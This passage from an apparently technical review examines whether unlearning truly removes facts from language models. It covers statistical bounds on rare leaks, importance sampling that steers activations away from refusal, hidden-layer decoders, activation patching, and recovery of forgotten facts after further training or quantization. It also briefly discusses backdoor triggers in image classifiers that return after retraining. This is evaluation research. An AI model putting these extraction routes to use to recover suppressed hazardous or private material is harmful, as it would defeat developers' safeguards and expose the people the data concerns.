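- Each limit has a 5% chance of being wrong, so up to about 20 of 400 could be wrong on average. For 95% confidence in all of them at once, the limit rises from about 3/n to 9/n.
- Stopping at the first clean round favours lucky rounds. A question with a constant leak rate of 5% has a 36% chance of passing a round of 20 samples, but a 74% chance of passing at least one of three. The developer should therefore draw new samples after deciding to stop.

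Checking for a match with the retrained model takes far fewer samples. For a question whose answer leaks 17% of the time, 200 samples are enough to estimate the rate to within about five percentage points.

These calculations hold only for the exact question and sampling settings tested. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that ordinary rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

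### Why the loop stalls

A leak that is never sampled adds nothing to the forget set. If each of the 400 TOFU questions leaked 1% of the time, a round of 20 samples per question would find leaks for only about 73. The other 327 would go into the next training step with only their original answers, and the squeezing effect could make unsampled paraphrases of those answers more likely.

Leaks become harder to find as the loop succeeds. At a leak rate of p, finding one leak takes 1/p samples on average, so each tenfold fall in the rate requires ten times as many samples. With 20 samples per question, the average number of leaks found per question is one at a leak rate of 5%, but only 0.2 at 1%.

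More rounds would provide more samples, but each round of RULE adds five epochs of training, much of it on answers the model has almost stopped giving. A developer could instead keep sampling the same model until a set number of leaks turns up before training again. This would take longer but would avoid some of the damage from unnecessary unlearning.

### Leaks the detector misses

The bounds assume a perfect detector. If the detector catches only 80% of leaks and misses the rest at random, the bound after 200 apparently clean answers rises from 1.5% to about 1.9%, and more sampling can compensate.

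An entailment model always gives the same answer the same score, so if it misses a particular wording of a leak, it will miss that wording in every later round. Suppose a model leaks in 20% of its answers and the detector cannot recognise a tenth of those leaks. Even if the loop eliminates every leak the detector recognises without making the others more common, the model still leaks in 2% of its answers. A user who asks 128 times then has a 92% chance of getting the information at least once, although the detector reports no leaks.

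To find such leaks, someone has to read a random sample of the answers that the detector passed, or score them with a different detector. The 3/n rule applies here too. If 300 answers turn out to contain no leaks, the upper limit on the share of missed leaks is 1%, which still allows a 72% chance of a leak within 128 attempts. If 3,000 answers contain none, the limit falls to 0.1% and that chance to 12%.

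False alarms can keep the loop from stopping. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers would flag about 80 of the 8,000 answers in each TOFU round. A loop that runs until a round has no flagged answers would then almost never end, and it would keep training the model to avoid harmless answers.

### Estimating what the samples have missed

Statistical methods can estimate the probability of an output that has rarely or never appeared. Researchers have tested the methods below on other problems, but not on unlearned models.

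The Good-Turing estimate uses answers that appear exactly once. If f₁ of n samples are answers that no other sample repeats, the probability that the next answer will be new is about

f₁ / n

In the first round of the invented example about Ji-Yeon Park, only the answer about managers appeared exactly once in 20 samples, so the estimate is 5%. Counting only leaked answers in f₁ would estimate the chance of a new leaked wording, which is the chance that matters when deciding whether to stop the loop.

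*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) shows that the estimate closely follows the true value on two artificial distributions. The paper also estimates how much each further sample lowers the unseen probability, as 2f₂/n², where f₂ is the number of answers seen exactly twice. In the example, one answer appeared twice, so the next sample should lower the 5% by about half a percentage point. A developer could use this figure to decide whether to keep sampling.

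The method assumes independent samples from a fixed model, so each round of training requires a new estimate. It also needs a rule for deciding when two answers are the same. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes that counting paraphrases separately makes the estimate too high. At temperature 1, almost every long answer may be worded differently, which would push the estimate towards 100%.

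The estimate is also too imprecise for rare leaks. At 95% confidence, an error bound given in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) comes to about 36 percentage points either way for 200 samples, and still nearly two points for 80,000. If no leak appears, the estimate for new leaks is zero, and the 3/n rule is more informative.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws answers from a second model that leaks more often, then corrects for the difference. If p(y | x) is the tested model's probability for an answer and q(y | x) the second model's, the estimated leak rate is

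average of ℓ(y) × p(y | x) / q(y | x), with y sampled from the second model

where ℓ(y) is 1 for a leak and 0 otherwise. Suppose the tested model gives one particular leaked answer 0.1% of the time and the second model gives it 50% of the time. About 50 of 100 samples will be leaks, each counting as 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 50 × 0.002 / 100 = 0.1%. Ordinary sampling would probably have found no leaks in 100 attempts.

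Angell and colleagues used this method to measure how often safety-trained models answer harmful requests. With greedy decoding, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 requests, but sampling 10,000 answers per request produced at least one harmful answer for 74% of them. They made the second model by shifting the tested model's internal activations away from refusal. The method matched ordinary sampling's estimates while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000.

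For unlearning, the original model is a natural choice for the second model because it still gives the answers readily. But the second model must be able to produce every answer the tested model can, preferably not too rarely. If unlearning has made an unusual paraphrase more likely, the original model may almost never produce it, and the estimate will usually be too low.

Angell and colleagues reduce this problem by mixing the two models' probabilities at each token, or by using the second model for only the first few tokens. Using it only at the start could work well for leaks like the price of the Northern Irish driving test, where one unlikely early token was the main obstacle.

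### When the search finds nothing

Importance sampling still depends on finding examples. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studied how often random inputs make a model choose a particular token under greedy decoding. For unlearning, this would mean varying the questions instead of the answers. The tokens had probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and each method could run the model only 65,536 times, so ordinary sampling would usually have estimated the probability as zero.

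Importance sampling gave the best estimates overall, but Wu and Hilton expect it to fail when a search can't find an input that triggers the token. So they also tried a method that doesn't need such an input. It splits each of n recorded activations into two parts, pairs every first part with every second part to make n² artificial activations, and counts how many would produce the token. This assumes the two parts are statistically independent.

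Wu and Hilton suggest that training could lower such an estimate directly. In principle, a developer could then keep reducing a leak after the loop no longer detects it.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while the recombination method tended to overestimate their probabilities. They propose dividing a rare event into a series of more likely steps. For example, six steps that each succeed one time in ten give a probability of one in a million. Their method was less biased, but it relies on a fitted model of the activations. When they penalised underestimates heavily, the recombination method could score better than theirs. A developer testing for leaks might also prefer an estimate that is too high. Both studies used very small models of one to four layers.

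### Forecasting from the worst questions

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use results on a small set of questions to predict the highest probability of an unwanted output for any question in a larger set. They measure the probability p that the model produces the unwanted output for each question and convert it to a score, −log(−log p). They fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of each score's rarity, and extend the line to rarer questions.

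For example, suppose the worst question in 100 typically leaks 0.1% of the time and the worst in 1,000 leaks 1% of the time. Extending a straight line through these two points gives about 4.6% for the worst in 10,000 and about 13% for the worst in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the worst result among up to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Because the forecast relies on only ten of the questions, it can change a lot from one test set to another.

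The method assumes that the test questions come from the same distribution as the questions users will ask. Questions that the loop has trained on probably leak less than new ones, so the forecast would need questions kept out of the loop. It also needs about ten questions with measurable leak rates, so it has little data to use if almost none of the questions leak.

Most of the experiments use a single run of the model to calculate the probability of one particular harmful answer, without sampling. A developer could do the same for known wordings of a forgotten fact, even those too rare to appear in samples. Adding up the probabilities of these complete answers gives a lower limit on the leak rate, because the model may also reveal the fact in other wordings.

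## Does a model that no longer leaks still hold the knowledge?

Sampling shows only how a model answers the questions it is asked. Even if RULE removed every leak from those answers, the model could still reveal an unlearned fact in reply to a different question. The fact could also remain in the model's internal activations, and further training might bring it back.

### Inferring a forgotten fact from related ones

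Suppose a developer makes a model forget that Mount Fuji is a volcano. If the model still knows that the mountain has a summit crater and that volcanic activity forms craters, a user can infer the forgotten fact. The example comes from Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), whose paper on correlated knowledge has the same main title, *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, as the later one by Reisizadeh and colleagues.

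The researchers chose 200 facts that both Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B already knew from YAGO3-10, a database built largely from Wikipedia. After unlearning, they asked each model about related facts, with "yes", "no" and "unknown" as the options. They kept the facts that the model affirmed with enough confidence, meaning that the entropy of the three probabilities was at most 1 bit, the value for an even split between "yes" and one other option. They then joined these facts into paths of up to three steps from the subject of the forgotten fact to its object. A judge model read only the facts on these paths and rated from 0 to 5 how strongly they implied the forgotten one.

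One fact targeted for unlearning was that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. Unlearning raised the entropy for this fact from 0.25 to 1.13, so the model no longer affirmed it confidently. But the model still affirmed that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties, and that this company owns Brookfield Place. The judge could still infer the architect from these two facts. The inference is plausible but not certain, since an owner can buy a building that someone else commissioned.

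The table shows how far unlearning lowered the judge's rating, as a share of the rating before unlearning. For the direct test, the judge saw only the target fact and the model's confidence in it. The last column gives the share of answers about nearby facts that stayed the same. LoRA runs train a small set of added weights, and full runs train all the weights. NegGrad+ is essentially GradDiff.

| Model and method | Direct test | With related facts | Nearby answers unchanged |
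|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, NPO (LoRA, sentences) | 0.181 | 0.010 | 0.989 |
| Llama, NPO (LoRA, questions) | 0.690 | 0.585 | 0.936 |
| Llama, NegGrad+ (full, questions) | 0.956 | 0.904 | 0.175 |
| Qwen, NPO (LoRA, sentences) | 0.389 | 0.244 | 0.943 |
| Qwen, SCRUB (LoRA, sentences) | 0.715 | 0.516 | 0.746 |

Related facts reduced the measured success of unlearning by more than 30% in over half of the settings. The gap nearly closed for NegGrad+ on Llama, but only because unlearning had changed most of the model's other answers too. In one set of runs that left other knowledge largely intact, the gap widened with more epochs of unlearning. It may also widen in the loop, which adds many epochs aimed at the same direct questions.

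A retrained model would often fail this test too. If the developer is allowed to keep documents about who owns Brookfield Place, someone could draw the same inference from a model trained only on those documents. Wei and colleagues therefore measure whether an outsider can still find out the fact, a stricter standard than whether the model matches a retrained one.

Blocking every inference would mean suppressing facts the developer wants to keep. *What Should Remain After Forgetting* gives a lower bound on the resulting error. If a retrained model gives answers from some group with probability ρ, and the unlearned model gives them with probability at most α, the two models' answer distributions differ by at least ρ − α. On TOFU, the retrained model gives answers that count as leaks 16.9% of the time and RULE-GradDiff does so 0.1% of the time, so their distributions must differ by at least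 about 0.17 on average.

### Questions that take several steps

In Wei and colleagues' experiment, the judge did the reasoning, while Qian and colleagues tested whether the unlearned model could do it. For example, if the forgotten fact is that Louis Joseph was a citizen of France, they ask on which continent he held citizenship. The question doesn't mention France, but the model needs the forgotten fact to answer "Europe".

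They wrote questions with six logical structures and measured what percentage of the original model's accuracy unlearning removed. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| What the question requires | Gradient ascent | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling the fact directly | 72.0 | 71.9 | 22.0 |
| Following a chain of facts | 82.8 | 60.6 | 33.0 |
| Applying a general rule to a case | 76.7 | 63.0 | 6.8 |
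| Recognising another name for the subject | 69.1 | 59.9 | 81.6 |
| Finding what several subjects share | 74.7 | 44.3 | 87.9 |
| Ruling out the alternatives | 33.3 | 31.4 | 81.3 |
| Reasoning back from a negative | 88.6 | 26.8 | 10.6 |

NPO cut accuracy by 72% on direct questions but by only 27% on questions that require reasoning back from a negative. Questions that chain facts together, the only type in most earlier benchmarks, were among the easier ones for NPO to suppress. The pattern was quite different for RMU, so no single type of question would expose every method's weaknesses. A sixth method, which shifts the model's attention away from important words, made Llama 44% more accurate on the questions that require reasoning back from a negative.

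Some of the remaining accuracy must come from guessing. "Europe" is an easy guess, and a question that rules out alternatives makes guessing easier. Qian and colleagues compare each unlearned model only with the original, so their scores do not show how well a retrained model would guess.

Random sampling makes the problem worse. It recovered answers to 59% of the multi-step questions that an NPO model seemed to have forgotten on Llama, 32% on Qwen3-14B and 47% on Qwen3-32B. These rates are two to ten percentage points higher than those for direct questions. RULE could also sample answers to multi-step questions, but a developer would have to write the questions first. RULE did less well on MUSE-News, where the test questions differ from those in the loop, which suggests that it would not suppress such leaks automatically.

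### Leaks outside an agent's final answer

An agent is a language model that works in steps, writing out its reasoning and calling tools such as a database before it answers. Each step produces text that may contain the forgotten fact. In *K-Bench*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) invented 5,000 people and stored their personal details in one of four places: the model's weights, its prompt, a searchable text collection or a database. They checked six channels for the details, including the reasoning, the tool results, the final answer and a summary the agent wrote afterwards on request.

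The case closest to ordinary unlearning is a secret stored in the model's weights. Before unlearning, a Llama 3.1 8B agent revealed the secret in its final answer to 15.2% of questions. Counting the summary too raised the figure to 68.2%, and the other channels added nothing. Part of the gap arose because about 45% of the runs broke down before the agent gave a properly formatted answer. Even so, reading all the channels instead of only the answer changed the verdict on four of the six interventions that Yu and colleagues compared on this model.

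None of the twenty published and tested methods for removing information from the weights demonstrably did so. Only one intervention stopped the leaks and left the agent usable. It detects questions about protected people and scrambles the names before they reach the model. This lowered the leak rate from 68.2% to 0.3% on Llama and kept the rate for other people at 73.7%, but the secret stays in the weights.

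Yu and colleagues stored the details in a database and applied a filter to the agent's reasoning. The share of final answers containing the secret fell from 83.2% to 46.3%, but the share of questions with a leak in any channel stayed at about 86%. They describe this as leakage migrating between channels, which is slightly misleading because the tool results contained the secret just as often before the filter as after. The filter also acts on the agent's text rather than the model's weights, so this result does not show that changing the weights pushes a secret from one channel to another.

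The leak rates probably underestimate how often the model would leak to a persistent user, because Yu and colleagues used greedy decoding and a fixed set of questions, and never followed up on what an earlier answer had revealed.

### How the output layer can hide what the model knows

A model can also hold a fact that never appears in any text it writes. Its last step turns a hidden vector h, a long list of numbers computed from the text so far, into logits:

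z = Wh + b

where W is a matrix and b a vector. Moving h by a distance a in some direction v changes the logits by aWv. If all the entries of Wv are equal, every logit changes by the same amount, and the softmax gives exactly the same probabilities as before. Any information that h carries along v then has no effect on the output.

It is easy to create a direction in the hidden vectors that has no effect on the logits. If v is a unit vector, replacing the output matrix W with W − Wvvᵀ removes the effect of v on the logits without changing any hidden vector.

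Reisizadeh and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem. They call v ε-insensitive if every entry of Wv lies within ε of some common value. Let S be the sensitive content, Z the next token and C the text so far. The position of h along v is the sum of a part μ, which depends on S, and random noise with variance τ². Then

- information about S in the hidden vector ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ)/τ²)
- information about S in the next token, given C ≤ ε² × variance of μ

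Here N(μ), the entropy power, measures how spread out μ is, and equals its variance if μ follows a normal distribution. Suppose μ is normal with variance 1, the noise has variance 0.01 and ε is 0.1. The hidden vector then contains at least 2.3 nats of information about S, while the output contains at most 0.01. For comparison, the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question carries about 0.7 nats. Lowering ε to zero removes the leak from the output without changing the lower bound for the hidden vector.

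The theorem's assumptions fit real language models poorly. It needs noise that is independent of the text, but a model normally computes h from the text with no randomness. The lower bound is also uninformative when S has finitely many possible values, since N(μ) is then zero. The simpler argument about W needs neither assumption, and it is enough to show that a model can hold knowledge that its outputs don't reveal. Experiments are needed to determine whether unlearning produces such models.

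### Reading answers from the hidden layers

Researchers had begun to look for this kind of remaining knowledge by 2024. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) describes several early studies. In one, trained classifiers found forgotten knowledge in hidden states when tests of the output did not. In another, unlearning had mostly changed how strongly the last layers used their stored information, and had left that information unchanged.

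Reisizadeh and colleagues go further and generate whole answers from the hidden layers. For each layer of an unlearned model, they train a new output layer that predicts answers from that layer's activations. They train it on 80% of the forget questions and test it on the other 20%.

On TOFU, nearly all the unlearning methods leaked more from hidden layers than from the normal output. On MUSE-News, the models reproduced almost none of the articles' text, but the trained decoders recovered a substantial amount of it from several layers. For example, when asked in which year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish, the NPO model answered 2004, while a decoder at layer 28, three layers before the last, gave the correct year, 2005. On WMDP's biology questions, models unlearned with GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO scored almost zero for hazardous content in their ordinary answers,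 but decoders again recovered much of it. RMU had done well in earlier tests that used simple classifiers on multiple-choice questions, but it leaked heavily when the decoders generated free-form text.

A decoder trained on most of the forget answers could learn how such answers usually look, or facts about an author that help with the remaining questions. Reisizadeh and colleagues report no decoder results for a retrained model, an important control, so it is unclear how much of the recovered information the unlearned model had kept. They also did not test RULE.

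### PARS

Their remedy, Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression or PARS, trains the model against such decoders. It minimises

forget loss + α × retain loss − β × average decoder loss

where the decoders are the best available for the current model, and α and β are positive constants. A high decoder loss means that the decoders predict the forget answers badly, so the last term rewards the model for making its hidden layers uninformative. The forget loss is that of NPO. On both TOFU and MUSE-News, PARS uses decoders at four layers and takes about two hours longer than NPO.

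In the paper's results table, PARS lowers the entailment score on TOFU from 0.267 to 0.130 and reduces leak@64 by about 13%, from 0.843 to 0.737. The paper's introduction reports much larger effects, with perfect forgetting by the entailment score and an 82.7% reduction in leak@64. The retrained model leaks less than PARS's 0.737 even at k = 128, and RULE-GradDiff's leak@64 is 0.029 on a model of the same size.

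PARS also gives the forget answers a membership score of −104.6, while every other model in the comparison scores between −1.8 and −6.3. Reisizadeh and colleagues treat a lower score as better. But without the retrained model's score, such an extreme value could equally mean that PARS has made these answers unnaturally improbable, which would help an observer identify them.

The two methods could complement each other, since RULE trains on the model's outputs and PARS on the contents of its hidden layers. Nobody has reported combining them.

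### Measuring the depth of unlearning

Activation patching avoids training a decoder. A researcher runs two models on the same text, copies the activations at one layer from the first model into the second, and lets the second model's later layers finish the calculation. If the second model can still predict the fact, the copied activations probably still contain it.

Lee, Kim and Jo use this to calculate an Unlearning Depth Score for each fact:

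1. Copy activations from the retrained model into the original model, one layer at a time, and record how much the log-probability of the true answer falls.
2. Repeat this with activations from the unlearned model.
3. Divide the second fall by the first at each layer, and limit the result to between 0 and 1.
4. Average over the layers, with more weight on those where the first fall was larger.

A score of 0 means the knowledge is intact, and 1 means unlearning removed as much as retraining would. For one answer, "historical fiction", activations from layer 13 of the retrained model lowered the log-probability by 1.299. Activations from the same layer of a model trained to say "I don't know" lowered it by 0.299, so the ratio at this layer was 0.23. The score over all layers was 0.21. A simpler method, which reads each layer through the model's fixed output layer, gave 0.80, and by that score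 the fact would have seemed mostly gone.

Comparison with a retrained model provides the control that the trained decoders lack. In a check on 60 models, half of them trained on the forget set, the model that had seen the data scored lower than the one that had not in 97.1% of pairs. A threshold of 0.77 separated the two groups best. A model trained on half of the forget set scored about 0.5, as expected.

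Most unlearning methods scored below that line. With the best settings for each method as judged by other measures, GradDiff scored 0.52, NPO 0.62, RMU 0.67 and SimNPO 0.74. AltPO, which trains the model to give plausible alternative answers, reached 0.82. Replacing the answer does not always work this well. The best model trained by ordinary fine-tuning to say "I don't know" scored only 0.25. A similar model scored 0.62 on yes-or-no questions but below 0.05 on each of names, titles and descriptions. UNDIAL, which trains the model on adjusted versions of its own probabilities, had the highest score, 0.87, but did very badly on membership tests.

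These results suggest that unlearning usually removes only part of the knowledge. The evidence comes only from TOFU, mostly from a model with 1 billion parameters. The score also cannot detect when unlearning has removed more than retraining would, because it stops at 1. A developer without a retrained model can still use the second step to rank methods. Across 150 unlearned models, this ranking was almost identical to the one made with a retrained model. However, the numbers then don't measure how close a model is to successful forgetting.

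### Why output tests cannot prove forgetting

According to Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) in *Forgetting by Rewriting*, measurements like these are necessary because no test of outputs can settle whether a model still holds the knowledge. Their proof starts with any model that passes an output test, even one that behaves exactly like a retrained model on every possible input. They add all the original model's hidden features to one of this model's layers and connect them to the output with weights of zero. The outputs do not change, so the new model passes the same test, but anyone who examines that layer can recover whatever the original features revealed.

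The argument shows that such a model can exist, but not how often unlearning produces one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for evidence in image classifiers. They used 14 methods to make a small network forget the handwritten digit 3, and nearly all of them lowered accuracy on that digit to 0.6% or less. One method deleted the output for "3" and left every hidden layer unchanged. They then compared the hidden layers with those of five retrained networks. No approximate method matched the retrained networks on every measure, because some kept too much information about the digit and others removed too much.

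Zero would also be the wrong target for hidden layers, because a network that has never seen a 3 still represents it partly through its similarity to other digits. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not test language models, but their construction does not depend on the type of network.

### Recovery after further training

If unlearning only hides knowledge, a little further training may bring it back. The table shows results from Reisizadeh and colleagues' experiments. The TOFU columns give the entailment score on forget questions, and the MUSE-News columns give the word overlap between the forgotten articles and the model's continuations of them.

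| Method | TOFU, before | TOFU, after | MUSE-News, before | MUSE-News, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.267 | Not tested | 0.563 | Not tested |
| GradDiff | 0.224 | 0.319 | 0.225 | 0.732 |
| NPO | 0.186 | 0.204 | 0.003 | 0.415 |
| SimNPO | 0.156 | 0.224 | 0.139 | 0.789 |
| PARS | 0.130 | 0.204 | 0.009 | 0.268 |

On MUSE-News, the NPO model reproduced almost nothing at first but then recovered most of the original score. PARS resisted best, but on TOFU it ended level with NPO. Its advantage over SAM, a version of NPO designed to withstand further training, is again smaller than stated in the paper's text. On MUSE-News, PARS scored 35% lower than SAM on reproducing text and 10% lower on questions, not the 61% and 19% given in the text.

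Some of the increase must be new learning, since GradDiff and SimNPO finished above the original model. For a fairer comparison, Lee, Kim and Jo gave the retrained model the same extra training. The unlearned models' word-overlap scores rose far more than the retrained model's. The published stability figure of 0.20 corresponds to a gain about nine times as large, which is hard to explain unless the unlearned models had kept much of the information. The depth scores barely changed during this training, so the knowledge seems to have been present before it began.

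Bhattacharjee and colleagues found the same thing with backdoors, hidden triggers that make an image classifier give the answer an attacker chose. Editing one layer cut the triggers' success rates to between 1.5% and 7.8%. When the edited layer was the last one, one step of further training raised the rates back to between 76% and 100%, while a clean network given the same step stayed at 1% to 2%.

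### Does this matter if users see only the output?

A company that serves a model through its own website or API can argue that hidden knowledge is harmless if nobody can access it. The construction by Bhattacharjee and colleagues partly supports this view. If two models give the same outputs for every input, users can't tell them apart from their answers, whatever their hidden layers contain. Suppressing the output may therefore be enough for a developer who wants to prevent disclosure.

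Some methods are designed for this situation. *What Should Remain After Forgetting* proposes one called EASE, which leaves the deployed model's weights untouched and corrects its logits as it answers:

corrected logits = original logits − β₁ × deletion logits + β₂ × compensation logits

Two small helper models supply the corrections. The first learns the forget set and similar retain examples, and the second learns only the similar retain examples. Subtracting the first helper's contribution and adding back the second's is meant to remove the forgotten material without damaging similar material. The company can update the helpers when new requests arrive, but the original model still contains everything it learned.

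This defence has to cover everything the user can see. Yu and colleagues tested eight models served through public interfaces, with the secret in the prompt, a text collection or a database, and found leaks in all 24 combinations, at rates from 16% to 100%. For the six newer models, the interface also returned the model's reasoning, which revealed the secret for at least 75% of questions when the secret was in the prompt. The tests involved no unlearning, so they show only how many ways a secret can leak through an interface. Multi-step questions also work through an interface, because they need only ordinary answers.

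Once a company releases a model's weights, anyone who downloads them can examine the hidden layers, choose the sampling settings, train the model further or run it without filters and corrections. The company can correct a model it serves itself when someone discovers a new leak, but it cannot recall downloaded copies. Even routine compression can undo unlearning. When Qian and colleagues stored the weights of NPO models at lower precision, a common way to save memory, the models correctly answered between 82% and 87% of the direct questions whose answers they had seemed to forget. Unlearning may change the weights so little that rounding erases the difference.
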